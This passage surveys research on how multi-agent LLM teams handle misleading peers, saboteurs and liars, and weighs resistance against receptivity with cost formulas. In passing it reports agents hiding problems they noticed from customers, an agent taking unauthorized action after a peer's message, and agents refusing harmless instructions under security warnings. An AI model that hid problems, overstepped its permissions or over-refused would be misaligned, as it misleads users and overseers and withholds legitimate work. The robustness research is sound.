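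Much of this poor result comes from web navigation, where the harness scored 70.8% with a malicious adviser and 66.7% with a helpful one, both below the 79.2% that the agents achieved alone. With six models and four tasks, the shortfall is two or three solved tasks out of 24, so it may be due to chance. In code merging, the harness would be the best choice when between 40% and 83% of advisers are malicious. In online buying, agents using the harness did about as well as agents with no adviser.

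The warning's effect also depended on the task. It raised scores by 25 to 28 points in web navigation and buying when the advice was malicious, but by only 0.8 points in code merging. When the advice was helpful, the warning lowered code-merging scores by 5.8 points. Telling an agent to follow only correct advice may do little when the adviser gives it a technical reason to believe the wrong change is correct.

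All these thresholds give every failure equal weight, so a designer who fears an irreversible mistake would accept protection at a lower share of malicious advisers. The thresholds would also be lower if the helpful advisers made mistakes, because there would be less good advice to lose.

The harness depends on the model's ratings being accurate. In a supplementary test, Robinson and colleagues used ten puzzles from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The models were worse at recognizing harmful moves in these puzzles, and the warning protected them better than the harness did. The harness also makes three queries for each decision, so it produces more text than the warning and costs more to run.

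### Misleading suggestions from users

An agent working on a longer task can recover after accepting bad advice, and experiments with mistaken users show how often it does. In 2026, researchers added a confident but wrong suggestion to tasks from six existing agent tests, including bug fixing, command-line work and customer service. For the bug-fixing tasks, a language model that could see the correct repair wrote a comment in the user's voice, beginning "I think" and pointing to the wrong file, cause or change. A saboteur might send the same kind of message, although the user in these experiments wasn't hostile.

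Three Gemini models fixed 77% to 80% of the bugs without the suggestion and 69% to 71% with it. The drop was larger on command-line tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

When given the suggestion, five models failed to fix 13% to 29% of the bugs they had fixed without it. These figures somewhat overstate the harm, because the models' output varies randomly between runs and they would have failed some of the tasks on a second attempt anyway. On another set of programming tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash failed 6.5% of those it had previously solved, even though its overall score rose slightly.

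In the runs that failed, the agents usually began to follow the suggestion almost immediately. In the runs that succeeded, they either saw the flaw at once or gathered evidence against it from their tools' output. Agents that had started in the wrong direction could use this evidence to recover. When the researchers ordered two models to follow the misleading suggestions exactly, the models still fixed 50.2% and 60.6% of the bugs because they ran tests and corrected themselves, which an agent cannot do when answering a quiz question.

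The agents also sometimes failed to disclose problems they had noticed. In the customer-service tasks, the three Gemini models recognized the problem in their private reasoning in about 92% of conversations, but in 23% to 34% of those conversations they never told the customer.

A general warning that users may propose the wrong solution recovered 12 to 19 points for the three Gemini models in command-line tasks, but changed their bug-fixing scores by at most 2. The researchers didn't add correct suggestions of the same kind, so their results can't show how much useful advice the warned agents would have refused. In one control, they kept any suggestions in the original bug reports, and success rates hardly changed, but they didn't test the warning in that condition. *Under the Influence* found losses under helpful advice, which is a reason to measure how often warned agents refuse correct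 advice before adopting such a warning.

### Checking advice instead of distrusting it

An agent with tools can check an adviser's claim instead of deciding whether to trust the adviser. Yang and colleagues found that telling agents to verify what a tool returned reduced their use of false content from all three tools, while their accuracy with correct returns stayed largely intact. This was a better tradeoff than the warning about manipulative advisers achieved, though the tasks were different. One likely reason is that verification gives the agent independent evidence, such as a second search or a fresh calculation.

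They also labeled search results as having low or high reliability. The "low" label reduced the use of false content in every model they tested, but labels only partly solved the problem. A label helps only if whoever assigns it knows which sources are reliable, and an adviser with hidden aims would claim to be reliable.

Checking uses resources, and agents can do too much of it. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios about working with an imperfect partner. Each scenario had three decisions, such as whether to rely on the partner, test its work, help it or take over. The prompts stated the partner's behavior and the cost of every action, so the researchers could calculate which choice had the lowest expected cost over the remaining decisions.

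A test is worth buying only if it is expected to improve later decisions enough to save more than its fee. In 32 scenarios no test met this condition, but six of the seven models often bought one. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. Of the 108 unnecessary tests the models bought, 61 would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have led to a better decision. In one scenario, six models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

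The models responded to evidence about the partner, but they often bought more protection than the evidence justified. In one pair of scenarios, the cheapest policy was to keep the ordinary contract after the partner succeeded and switch to one that paid for performance after it failed. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a success and a costlier guaranteed contract after a failure. Both were right to become more cautious after a failure, but they were already too cautious after a success. Both would have passed a test that checked only whether an agent becomes more careful after a failure.

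Excessive checking isn't inevitable, since GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios. But the partners in these scenarios were unreliable rather than deceitful, and the prompt told the model how they behaved. An agent facing an adviser with hidden aims would have to infer the adviser's behavior from the advice itself.

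## What individual firmness does to a team

The answer an agent settles on becomes advice to its teammates, so its firmness affects their accuracy as well as its own. A firm agent keeps a correct answer available for others to adopt, but when it is wrong, it keeps repeating its answer and rejects every correction. Agents that always yield tend to converge on whichever answer came first.

### Three agents over two rounds

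Suppose three agents, A, B and C, discuss questions that each have one right and one wrong answer. Alone, each agent is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They speak in the order A, B, C for two rounds. A opens with its own answer, and each later speaker reads the latest message and either keeps its current answer or switches. The team's answer is the majority after the second round.

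A firm agent never changes its answer, and a yielding agent always adopts the answer in the latest message. The table shows one question on which agent A starts out wrong and the other two agents start out right.

| Team | A, B, C after round 1 | A, B, C after round 2 | Team's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All yielding | wrong, wrong, wrong | wrong, wrong, wrong | Wrong |
| Only A firm | wrong, wrong, wrong | wrong, wrong, wrong | Wrong |
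| Only B firm | wrong, right, right | right, right, right | Right |
| All firm | wrong, right, right | wrong, right, right | Right |

When only B is firm, it stops A's error in the first round, and its answer reaches A in the second. But if B had started out wrong, its firmness would have spread the error to both other agents. A team with one firm agent always ends up with that agent's answer, so the team is exactly as accurate as that agent.

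The next table gives the results over many questions. It adds a team of discerning agents, each with 80% resistance and 80% receptivity.

| Team | Average agent's final accuracy | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All yielding | 70% | 70% |
| One firm, two yielding | 70% | 70% |
| Two firm, one yielding | 70% | 70% |
| All firm | 70% | 78% |
| All discerning | 89% | 90% |

Neither firmness nor yielding changes how often the average agent is right. Firmness helps the team only because it keeps the three answers independent, so two right agents can outvote a wrong one. A single yielding agent removes this benefit because it copies one of the firm agents, giving that agent's answer two of the three votes. The figures for discerning agents are optimistic because they are calculated as if every disagreement gave an agent a fresh chance to get the answer right.

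An agent that yields to a teammate can become more accurate while making its team less accurate. Suppose three agents answer independently and the team takes the majority answer. A and B are each right 70% of the time, and C is right 65% of the time. If all three are firm, the team is right on 76.3% of questions. If C yields and copies B, C's accuracy rises to 70%, but the team's falls to 70% because B and C now always form the majority.

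Yielding agents always agree in the end, which is an advantage in tasks where agreement is itself the goal. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, had networks of agents choose between red and blue. The agents earned a payoff only if they all chose the same colour, but half would earn more if that colour was red and the other half if it was blue. Jones and colleagues counted a move as stubborn when an agent chose a different colour from most of its neighbours. Games with more stubborn moves reached agreement less often (a correlation of −0.44), although a stubborn move can sometimes free a group that has split into settled clusters. Neither colour was correct, so the games don't show whether yielding makes agents abandon correct answers.

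### Debate compared with voting

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested whether discussion adds anything to a vote. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven tests, on subjects including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. The researchers counted the votes either immediately or after rounds of debate. In the version shown here, each agent read all five answers from the previous round.

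| Model | One agent alone | Vote, no debate | Vote after 2 rounds | Vote after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Voting without debate gave the best average for both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones.

To explain why debate adds so little, Choi and colleagues model each agent as giving every possible answer a weight and choosing at random in proportion to the weights. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself. If five agents each start with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one, each is right with probability 0.7, and on average 3.5 of their five answers will be right. The new weights then average 10.5 and 4.5, so the probability that an agent is right is still 0.7 on average.

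If all five agents happen to be right in a round, the probability rises to 12/15, or 80%. If only one is right, it falls to 8/15, or 53%. The gains and losses cancel on average. This makes the process a martingale, meaning the expected probability after the next round equals the current one. Debate still makes the agents' answers more alike, and voting helps less when agents share their mistakes.

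This result depends on the assumption that the agents have no discernment, meaning that they give a wrong answer as much weight as a right one (*R* + *P* = 1 in the accuracy formula). The theorem therefore applies to agents that only count answers, and it leaves open whether agents that can judge answers would gain from debate. Li and colleagues' panels of three did gain, correcting about three wrong majorities for every right one they overturned.

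Choi and colleagues found that the average agent's accuracy stayed nearly flat across rounds on most of their tests, as the theory predicts. The results on the arithmetic test are harder to reconcile with the theory. A vote among Qwen2.5-7B agents was right 99% of the time without debate and 67% after five rounds, while a single agent was right 81% of the time. Copying alone shouldn't bring a team so far below the accuracy of a single member, so the debate must have done some other harm.

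The experimenters also tried making agents firm only when they were right, by locking in correct answers and letting wrong ones change. Over five rounds, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from about 71% to 83%. The method requires the answer key, and part of the gain is luck, because an agent that reaches the right answer by chance in any round keeps it.

A practical substitute that locked in an agent's answer whenever it matched the previous round's majority reached 75.2%. Another, in which agents adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time, reached 75.8%. Both recovered most of what debate had lost, but neither beat the 76.9% from voting at the start.

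### When each agent holds part of the evidence

Voting first works when every agent can attempt the whole problem. If each agent knows only some of the facts, most can't answer until they talk, and refusing all advice would leave the team without an answer. Yan, Yue and colleagues (*When Truth Is Distributed*, 2026) studied this situation with 120 stories in which characters move an object around. Five agents each saw part of the story and had to work out where the object ended up. Three of them together had enough information to reconstruct every move.

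Exactly two agents saw the object reach its final place. Both reported truthfully in the honest version of each story, while in the other version one lied and the other told the truth. After reading all the testimony, the agents discussed it for three rounds and voted. Yan and colleagues ran every story with teams of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5.

When all witnesses were honest, at least three of the four agents other than the potential liar chose the right place in 72.5% of runs. With one liar, they did so in 14.2%. In about half of the failures with a liar, a majority chose the false place, and in the rest, no place had a majority. Grok-4.5 teams found the truth most often when everyone was honest and least often with a liar, so a team's performance when all its members are honest is a poor guide to its performance when one is lying.

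About 85% of the final gap between the honest version and the version with a liar was already there once the agents had read the testimony, before they began their discussion. Discussion then raised the rate of correct majorities by 10.8 points in the honest version and the rate of false majorities by 15.8 points in the version with a liar.

Yan and colleagues traced the true and false claims through the messages of the three agents who had not witnessed the object's final move. After the first round of discussion, no agent was using both claims. By the second round, 82.9% of the agents that had held only the true claim had added the false one, while only 38.3% of those that had held only the false claim had added the true one. The agents referred to the two witnesses at similar rates, so they had heard the true claim, but 70.7% of their statements endorsed the liar's account and 25.4% endorsed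 the honest witness's.

The liar's continued presence explains some of the difference. In a further test with GPT-5.5, many agents went on holding only the true claim when the liar gave its false testimony and then left, but almost none did when it stayed to argue. The false claim also passed through longer chains of retelling. By the third round, among agents holding a single claim, the false claim was an average of 2.7 steps from its source, compared with 1.3 for the true claim.

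Fewer than 45% of the agents holding both the true and the false claim voted for the right place. This may be because every lie made the false place seem like the more recent one. For instance, an honest witness might report that someone put a toy in a box, and the liar might add that someone later moved it back to a drawer. An agent has no reason to see a conflict between these reports, so it can believe both and conclude that the toy is in the drawer.

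A single false statement was enough to cause most of the harm. When the GPT-5.5 agent lied once and left, the other agents found the truth in about 37 of 120 stories, compared with 93 when it left without saying anything of substance. Honest agents continued to discuss the false claim, and 197 of the 273 that still mentioned it in the last round supported it.

These results don't establish how well a perfectly discerning team would have done. The other agents had enough evidence to find the truth when the liar was silent, but they may not always have had enough to show that the liar's account was false. The models also did little or no reasoning before they answered.

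Adding cautious members made the team less likely to agree on a false answer but did not help it find the truth. Yan and colleagues brought in three observers who had seen none of the events and rarely endorsed either witness. When the observers joined the discussion, majorities for the wrong place fell by 90%, but majorities for the right place also fell, as the team became less willing to reach any conclusion.

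### One agent that decides for the group

In some systems, one agent reads its peers' answers and decides for everyone, so the result depends on how well that agent judges those answers. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, tested such an agent with five peers on questions about social bias, academic subjects and the choice of software tools. Honest peers tried to answer correctly, while adversaries all argued for the same wrong answer. Each peer normally gave one sentence of reasoning.

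Most models stayed fairly accurate when one or two of their five peers were adversaries, but their accuracy collapsed when three were. When all five peers were adversaries, Gemma3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. The reasoning model o4-mini showed the same pattern, and its accuracy dropped most sharply at three adversaries.

A plain vote among the peers would fail at the same point, because three adversaries out of five are a majority. The deciding agents may have done little more than count answers. One of them, when asked to explain a mistake, replied that it had followed the majority.

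In other tests, the deciding agent was easier to mislead than a vote count would be, since a vote gives a long argument no more weight than a short one. When a single adversary wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, accuracy on bias questions whose text contained the answer fell by about 10 points for Qwen2.5-14B and 3 to 4 points for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

Stronger adversaries also did more damage. Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate when its three adversaries were copies of the 14B model instead of copies of itself, and in one recorded case it sided with a single 14B adversary against four peers that had the right answer. Qwen2.5-14B did better against 7B adversaries than against 14B ones. Adversaries from the same model family were sometimes more persuasive than GPT-4o, a more capable model from another family.

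Giving more weight to a stronger peer or a fuller argument is often reasonable, because among honest peers these are signs that an answer is right. Ko and colleagues strengthened and lengthened only the wrong answers, so their tests measure how much this habit harms a team among adversaries, but not how much it helps when the best-argued answer is correct. In the main tests, the deciding agent also had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

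### Compromise with experts and saboteurs

A team may also give its strongest member too little weight. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents tasks that psychologists have used with people. In one, the agents ranked 15 items by importance for the survival of a crew stranded on the moon. Rankings were scored by their distance from NASA's. One agent, the expert, had information that explained the right ranking. The agents discussed the problem for four rounds without assigned roles.

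Across three tasks of this kind, the teams' errors were 56% to 99% larger than the expert's. Telling the team who the expert was hardly changed the result on the two survival tasks. On the third, a choice between election candidates, it reduced the excess error from 99% to 74%. The teams didn't fully use the expert's knowledge even when they knew who had it.

The transcripts show agents compromising when they disagree. In one discussion, the expert argued against ranking a heating unit higher, because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon and their spacesuits controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged these points, then proposed a compromise rank.

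On the moon and election tasks, teams did worse when non-experts proposed more compromises (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69 with the gap between team and expert) and better when non-experts deferred more to the expert. Teams also did worse when the expert yielded. The best results therefore occurred when the expert was firm and the non-experts yielded, so no single level of firmness would suit both roles. These findings are correlational, and none of the correlations was statistically significant on the second survival task.

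Pappu and colleagues also tested teams that combined different models on 100 questions from each of five harder tests. In these teams, the expert might change from question to question.

| | MMLU Pro | GPQA | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.5% | 78% | 52% | 29% | 73.5% |
| Team | 86% | 76% | 51% | 28% | 63% |
| Team told who the expert is | 86% | 83% | 60% | 36% | 75% |
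| At least one member right | 91.8% | 88.8% | 62.3% | 47.5% | 79% |

The paper's main result is that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, but this compares them with the last row, which no single model achieved. The best single model beat the teams by 2 points or less on four of the five tests, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 100 questions. The gap was large only on MATH-500. When the researchers named the expert for each question, teams beat the best single model on four tests. However, the researchers identified each expert by checking which models had answered the question correctly, so a designer wouldn't normally know which model to name.

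Pappu and colleagues suggest that the tendency to compromise may also protect a team from a bad member. When they gave one agent the worst possible ranking on the two survival tasks and told it to sabotage the team, the team's results got only slightly worse.

A simple average shows how this could work. Suppose an item's correct rank is 10 and three agents put it at 7. If the fourth is an expert who says 10, the average is 7.75, less than one place better than the other three agents' answer. If the fourth is a saboteur who says 1, the average is 5.5, which is 1.5 places worse than their answer but much closer to correct than the saboteur's. Adding more agents dilutes the influence of both the expert and the saboteur, and in these experiments teams of eight fell further behind their expert than teams of two or four.

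The evidence for this protection is weak. Each condition had only three runs, the teams with a saboteur contained no expert, and the researchers didn't test whether compromise was what limited the damage. Averaging also works only when there are intermediate answers. Two agents can settle on a rank between 7 and 10, but they can't average two possible locations for a missing object.

One liar did far more harm in the object-tracking stories than one saboteur did in the survival ranking. What the agents already knew may explain the difference. Agents ranking survival items had a reasonable opinion about each one, so they could check a bad suggestion against it. In the object-tracking stories, agents relied on others for facts they had never seen, and the liar had been in a position to see them.

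### Who can correct whom

A firm agent with a wrong answer does less harm if another agent can overrule it. In *On the Resilience of Multi-Agent Systems with Malicious Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared three team structures by adding a faulty agent to existing systems that ran on GPT-3.5. In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next and gets no reply. In a flat team, agents talk to one another as equals. In a hierarchical team, one agent oversees others that talk among themselves.

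Huang and colleagues made an agent faulty either by rewriting its instructions so that it introduced subtle errors or by adding errors directly to its messages. In their 2024 preprint, performance fell least in hierarchical teams, by 23.6%, compared with 46.4% and 49.8% for the other two structures. The revised version published in 2025 reports much smaller losses (5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7%), and hierarchical teams still lost the least. Huang and colleagues attribute this advantage to the top agent, which sees several versions of the same work and can choose among them.

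Only two systems represented each structure, and they also differed in other ways. Both linear systems were built to write code, the task on which errors did the most damage, so the task may partly explain their poor results. The benefit of hierarchy also depends on where the fault lies. In Ko and colleagues' study, the deciding agent ranked above five peers and still failed when most of them gave the same wrong answer.

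Huang and colleagues then tried two ways of helping teams recover. One adds an inspector, a separate agent that reviews and corrects messages before the others receive them. The other makes every agent a challenger by adding permission to dispute incoming messages to its instructions. Both improved performance when a team contained a faulty agent. A mistaken inspector can alter a correct message before any other agent reads it, whereas a mistaken challenge leaves the original in view.

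In a few systems, the added errors even raised accuracy. An obvious error led other agents to ask for a new version, and the agent writing that version sometimes fixed earlier errors along with the added one. This repair required one agent to object and another to accept the objection.

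## Weighing the two errors in system design

The accuracy formula weights every wrong answer equally, which suits a quiz. Outside a quiz, one of the two errors often does more harm than the other, so a remedy that lowers accuracy can still be worth using if it prevents the more harmful error.

### Adding costs to the formula

Let *L* be the loss when misleading advice makes an agent give up a right answer, and *K* the loss when an agent keeps a wrong answer after correct advice. Then

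Expected loss = *m*(1 − *R*)*L* + *g*(1 − *P*)*K*

As before, *R* is resistance and *P* is receptivity. Here *m* is the share of all problems on which a right agent meets misleading advice, and *g* is the share on which a wrong agent meets correct advice. A remedy that raises resistance and lowers receptivity pays only if

*m* × (gain in *R*) × *L* > *g* × (loss in *P*) × *K*

For the Reflection instruction that Hussain and Nielbo tested on MMLU (+7.9 and −15.3 points), *L* must exceed about 1.9 times *K* when *m* = *g*, as with an equally accurate peer. If a wrong agent receives correct advice three times as often as a right agent receives misleading advice, *L* must exceed 5.8 times *K*.

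The designer can also make the agent ignore all advice from its peers, which sets *R* to 100% and *P* to zero. With *m* = *g*, this policy beats Reflection once *L* is more than 2.6 times *K*, so Reflection is the best of the three policies only when *L* is between 1.9 and 2.6 times *K*.

### A mathematics team and a stranger's advice

Suppose a program checks a mathematics team's final answers and sends the wrong ones back. Each agent is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, so *m* and *g* are both about 19%. *L* equals *K* because both errors end in a wrong answer and the program treats all wrong answers alike. The final check reduces the harm from both errors by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 1 and reflection isn't worthwhile.

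Now suppose an agent maintains a company's servers and an unknown agent suggests a command. The maintenance agent picks the right action 75% of the time, and its mistakes are harmless, such as leaving a slow program running. The unknown agent is right 90% of the time, but its bad suggestions destroy data, which is 20 times as bad as missing an improvement. That makes *m* 7.5% and *g* 22.5%.

The table gives the expected loss per 1,000 decisions, counting each missed correction as 1.

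| Policy | Checked mathematics | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 123 | 467 |
| Reflection | 137 | 383 |
| Ignore all advice | 188 | 225 |
| Check the advice when it differs | 38 | 173 |

The last row assumes a check that passes 90% of correct advice and 10% of misleading advice. The mathematics team already has a checking program and could run it as soon as two agents disagree, instead of waiting for a final answer.

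For the server agent, ignoring a stranger who is right 90% of the time halves the loss. Reflection also helps, but much less. These figures illustrate the method and don't predict how a real team would do, since the loss values are invented and the rates come from knowledge questions with four scripted peers.

The formula also leaves out cases in which the agent and its adviser are both wrong. Swapping one wrong answer for another changes nothing on a quiz, but an agent that takes actions can swap a harmless mistake for a destructive one, so the first two figures in the right-hand column are too low.

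### Setting the threshold by the action

*K* is small in the second case only because the agent's own mistakes are harmless. If the agent is about to delete the wrong database and a stranger tells it to stop, rejecting the advice is the irreversible error, while following it causes a short delay. A rule that makes the agent resist advice from all strangers would be harmful here.

The threshold should therefore depend on what each action would do. Suppose an agent and its adviser disagree, one of them is right, and the adviser is right with probability *p*. Following the advice has the lower expected loss when

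*p* > *L* / (*L* + *K*)

If following bad advice and rejecting good advice are equally harmful, an agent should accept advice only when *p*, the probability that the advice is correct, exceeds 50%. If following bad advice is 20 times as harmful as rejecting good advice, *p* must exceed 95%. If rejecting good advice is 20 times as harmful, a *p* of 5% is enough.

In the server example, the stranger is right in 75% of these disagreements, well short of 95%. If the suggestion passes the check described above, the odds that the suggestion is right rise from 3:1 to 27:1, or 96%, just enough to accept it. With a slightly worse check that passed 20% of misleading suggestions, the figure would rise only to 93%, and the agent should still refuse.

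Varying the threshold with the stakes is only a proposal. The experiments on Reflection gave the model the same instruction for every question, and the vigilance harness, which rates advised actions and tracks trust in the adviser, doesn't consider how harmful a mistake would be. Instructions also tend to change how firm the model is in general, so the threshold should probably be set in the software between the agent and its tools. That software could hold any command that deletes data until a check has passed, whoever proposed it, and let the agent follow any advice to pause. An attacker could still waste the team's time with false alarms, but that is a less serious failure.

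A threshold can also depend on the source, if the system knows who sent each message and what that sender may authorize. Robinson and colleagues report that during the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, an OpenAI agent reasoned against unauthorized action but went ahead after a peer's message appeared to permit it. A designer could guard against this by having agents accept permission only through a channel that peers can't write to. Peers could still supply evidence and suggestions, so the rule would only slightly reduce agents' receptivity to correct advice.

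### What general suspicion costs

Telling every agent to be suspicious is simpler. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects cooperation. Seven agents ran a simulated chemistry laboratory. After the agents had started work, the researchers sent one of them a malicious message meant to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. Agents that believed the message often passed it on in their own words.

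The researchers tried two kinds of defence. One added a warning to every agent's instructions. The other gave every agent a false memory of safely handling an unrelated malicious request, such as one to send the laboratory's microscope to some address. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses malicious requests, and an active version, in which it also acts to stop them from spreading.

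In a separate test, the researchers took 30 agents from the middle of ordinary simulations and gave each six harmless but unusual instructions. The table averages the results over five OpenAI models.

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive warning | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active warning | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive memory | 83.3% | 87.5% |
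| Active memory | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The warnings prevented explosions in about 11 more simulations out of 100 but lowered cooperation by 35 and 26 points, a loss that a designer who measured only explosions would have missed. One version of GPT-4o went from following 91.7% of the harmless instructions to 16.7% under the active warning. With GPT-3.5, the same warning lowered cooperation and also made explosions more common.

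If an explosion does thousands of times as much harm as a refused request, even the warnings are worth using. But the active memory protected the laboratory at least as well without reducing cooperation. Perhaps an example of malice helps an agent recognize malice, while a general warning makes it distrust anything unusual. This explanation is a guess that Peigné and colleagues didn't test.

Each figure for a single model rests on only 36 simulations, so the active memory's lead of about 2 points over the warnings could be chance. The passive memory did not help GPT-4o mini, whose laboratory exploded half the time with or without it. The models are old, and the newest dates from August 2024. Following an odd but harmless order is different from accepting a valid correction, so the effect of these memories on receptivity is still unknown.

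### Answering first and checking disagreements

To check disagreements, a system needs a record of each agent's answer from before it read the others' answers. Having every agent answer alone takes one model call per agent. It also keeps their errors independent, and in *Debate or Vote* a plain vote on such answers beat debate.

An agent that can see its first answer may cling to it, as Kumaran and colleagues found with Gemma. A designer could store that answer and use it to detect disagreements without showing it to the agent again. This should keep the agent open to advice, but it loses the extra resistance to misleading advice that a visible answer provides. Nobody seems to have measured the result for a whole team.

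Checking only the problems on which agents disagree saves a good deal of work. In the mathematics example, two agents disagree on at most 440 of every 1,000 problems, and checking those prevents about 85 wrong answers. The checks are worthwhile as long as preventing one wrong answer is worth the effort of about five checks. Checking the other problems would find only mistakes that both agents had made.

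That saving depends on the agents making independent errors. If the agents are copies of one model, more of the answers they agree on need checking. Where a shared mistake would be irreversible, the system should check the action even if every agent agrees.

Putting the evidence in the prompt and leaving the agent to weigh it is not enough. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, gpt-4o-mini had independent evidence for each database question but still lost most of its right answers when it received a wrong message from another agent. A safer design would run a test outside the agent and use the result to decide which answer to accept. The test might be a calculation for a mathematics problem or a set of automated tests for a program.

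Many questions have no such test. Step-by-step reasoning can replace one when the agent can derive the answer, and telling agents to verify has helped when they have tools. Both methods require extra text or calls.

### When peers are worth consulting

Agents that already agree have little to tell one another. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CONCAT*, built a system around this observation. It works as follows:

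1. Every agent answers alone. The system measures its confidence as the average probability the model gave to the words it wrote.
2. The system groups agents that gave the same answer, and the most confident agent in each group becomes its leader.
3. A formula predicts how much each leader would gain from reading each other leader's answer, and the system drops the least promising exchanges.
4. The leaders revise their answers. The other agents keep theirs.
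5. A final model call reads all the agents' answers and produces the team's answer.

The table gives accuracy and average time, in seconds, over three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. In solo voting, one model answers several times and its most common answer wins.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 58.9%, 6 s | 74.8%, 8 s | 85.2%, 24 s |
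| Solo voting | 62.7%, 25 s | 85.1%, 30 s | 87.0%, 91 s |
| CONCAT | 65.0%, 42 s | 86.0%, 30 s | 85.8%, 99 s |
| Full debate | 65.4%, 94 s | 85.3%, 60 s | 86.5%, 170 s |

CONCAT takes 42% to 56% less time than full debate, and its accuracy stays within a point of debate's. It compares less well with solo voting. With the smallest model, solo voting is faster than CONCAT but less accurate. With the middle model, it takes the same time and is almost as accurate, and with the largest it is both faster and more accurate. A designer with a strong model should therefore try solo voting before building a team.

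Ma and colleagues rank the team methods by accuracy divided by time but do not report this score for the solo methods. A single answer would score far higher than every team, because dividing by time rewards speed so heavily. The loss formula is a better way to weigh accuracy against time if the designer assigns a loss to each second of delay and adds it to the expected loss.

The paper doesn't report harmful and beneficial revisions for CONCAT, so its effect on each error can only be inferred. Because of the grouping, a leader reads one message for each rival answer, however many agents gave it. That should raise resistance, since a single wrong peer sways models less than several do. It should also lower receptivity, because a leader who is wrong no longer sees that four others agree on the right answer. The number of agents behind each answer may still matter at the last step, where the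 final call receives every agent's answer.

The formula for dropping exchanges predicts more benefit for leaders who are unsure. With the paper's settings, when a rival leader is 90% confident in a different answer, the predicted benefit of reading that rival is 0.92 for a leader who is 50% sure and 0.08 for one who is 95% sure. The system therefore protects confident answers whether they are right or wrong, so confident mistakes go uncorrected.

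This formula may add little. With Qwen2.5-14B, dropping exchanges at random gave 85.8% accuracy, compared with 86.0% for the formula, and took slightly less time. Removing the grouping had a larger effect, increasing the time by 55% and lowering accuracy by 1.5 points.

### Learning whom to trust

CONCAT judges a peer by its confidence on the current question. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can learn from another source of evidence, the peer's past answers.

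The researchers first gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, two peers, one always right and one always wrong, and showed it five earlier rounds of their answers. After training that rewarded right answers, the model solved 86.5% of a set of mathematics problems when its peers explained their reasoning. The researchers then swapped the peers' roles for the final question, so that the one with the good record was wrong. Accuracy fell only to 81.1%, which means the model had mostly ignored the records and judged the explanations.

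When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell to 48.7%, or to 5.4% if the peers gave answers without reasoning. The same model scored 64.9% after training without peers. During training with peers, one peer was always right, so the model never had to work out the answer itself.

Epistemic Context Learning separates judging the peers from answering the question. The agent first sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer's reliability. It then reads the new question, the peers' answers and the profile, without the raw history. Some versions also require the agent to name the most reliable peer in the first step, and training rewards it for naming the right one. Giving that reward without separating the steps made Qwen2.5-3B worse, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers.

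The main test used eight models, four peers and five earlier rounds. In the honest condition, Gemini 3 Flash worked beside three much weaker models. In the deceptive condition, one peer argued for the right answer, and the other three used reasoning with planted errors to argue for wrong ones. The table averages the published results for peers who explained their answers, from the version that names the most reliable peer.

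| Peers and test | Alone | Peers, no history | With profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, MMLU-Pro | 79.3% | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| Honest, GPQA | 75.9% | 86.9% | 86.6% |
| Deceptive, MMLU-Pro | 79.3% | 81.7% | 91.4% |
| Deceptive, GPQA | 75.9% | 74.7% | 81.3% |

Profiles of peers' track records helped most when the wrong peers were persuasive. They made little difference when the weaker peers were honest, perhaps because an agent can spot a weak model's errors without knowing its record. On GPQA questions with deceptive peers, agents without these records did slightly worse than they did alone, so a designer who couldn't supply the records would do better in that setting to leave the peers out.

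The test suits the method unusually well because one peer was always strong, and in the deceptive condition that peer was always right. An agent that identified that peer could copy all of its answers. The GPQA test also had only 40 questions, so each question is worth 2.5 points of a model's score.

Relying on peers' track records creates a new way for agents to be misled. When the researchers again swapped the peers' roles on the final question, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy dropped by more than 40%. Zhou and colleagues warn that agents may rely too much on a peer that later fails or comes under someone else's control. The vigilance harness would have the same weakness if its trust carried over between tasks.

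### Settling on one peer too early

Zhou and colleagues gave their agents a record of every peer. In an open system, an agent has to build these records itself by choosing whom to ask. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simple form. An agent delegated 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The agent saw how often it had used each peer and how well each had done.

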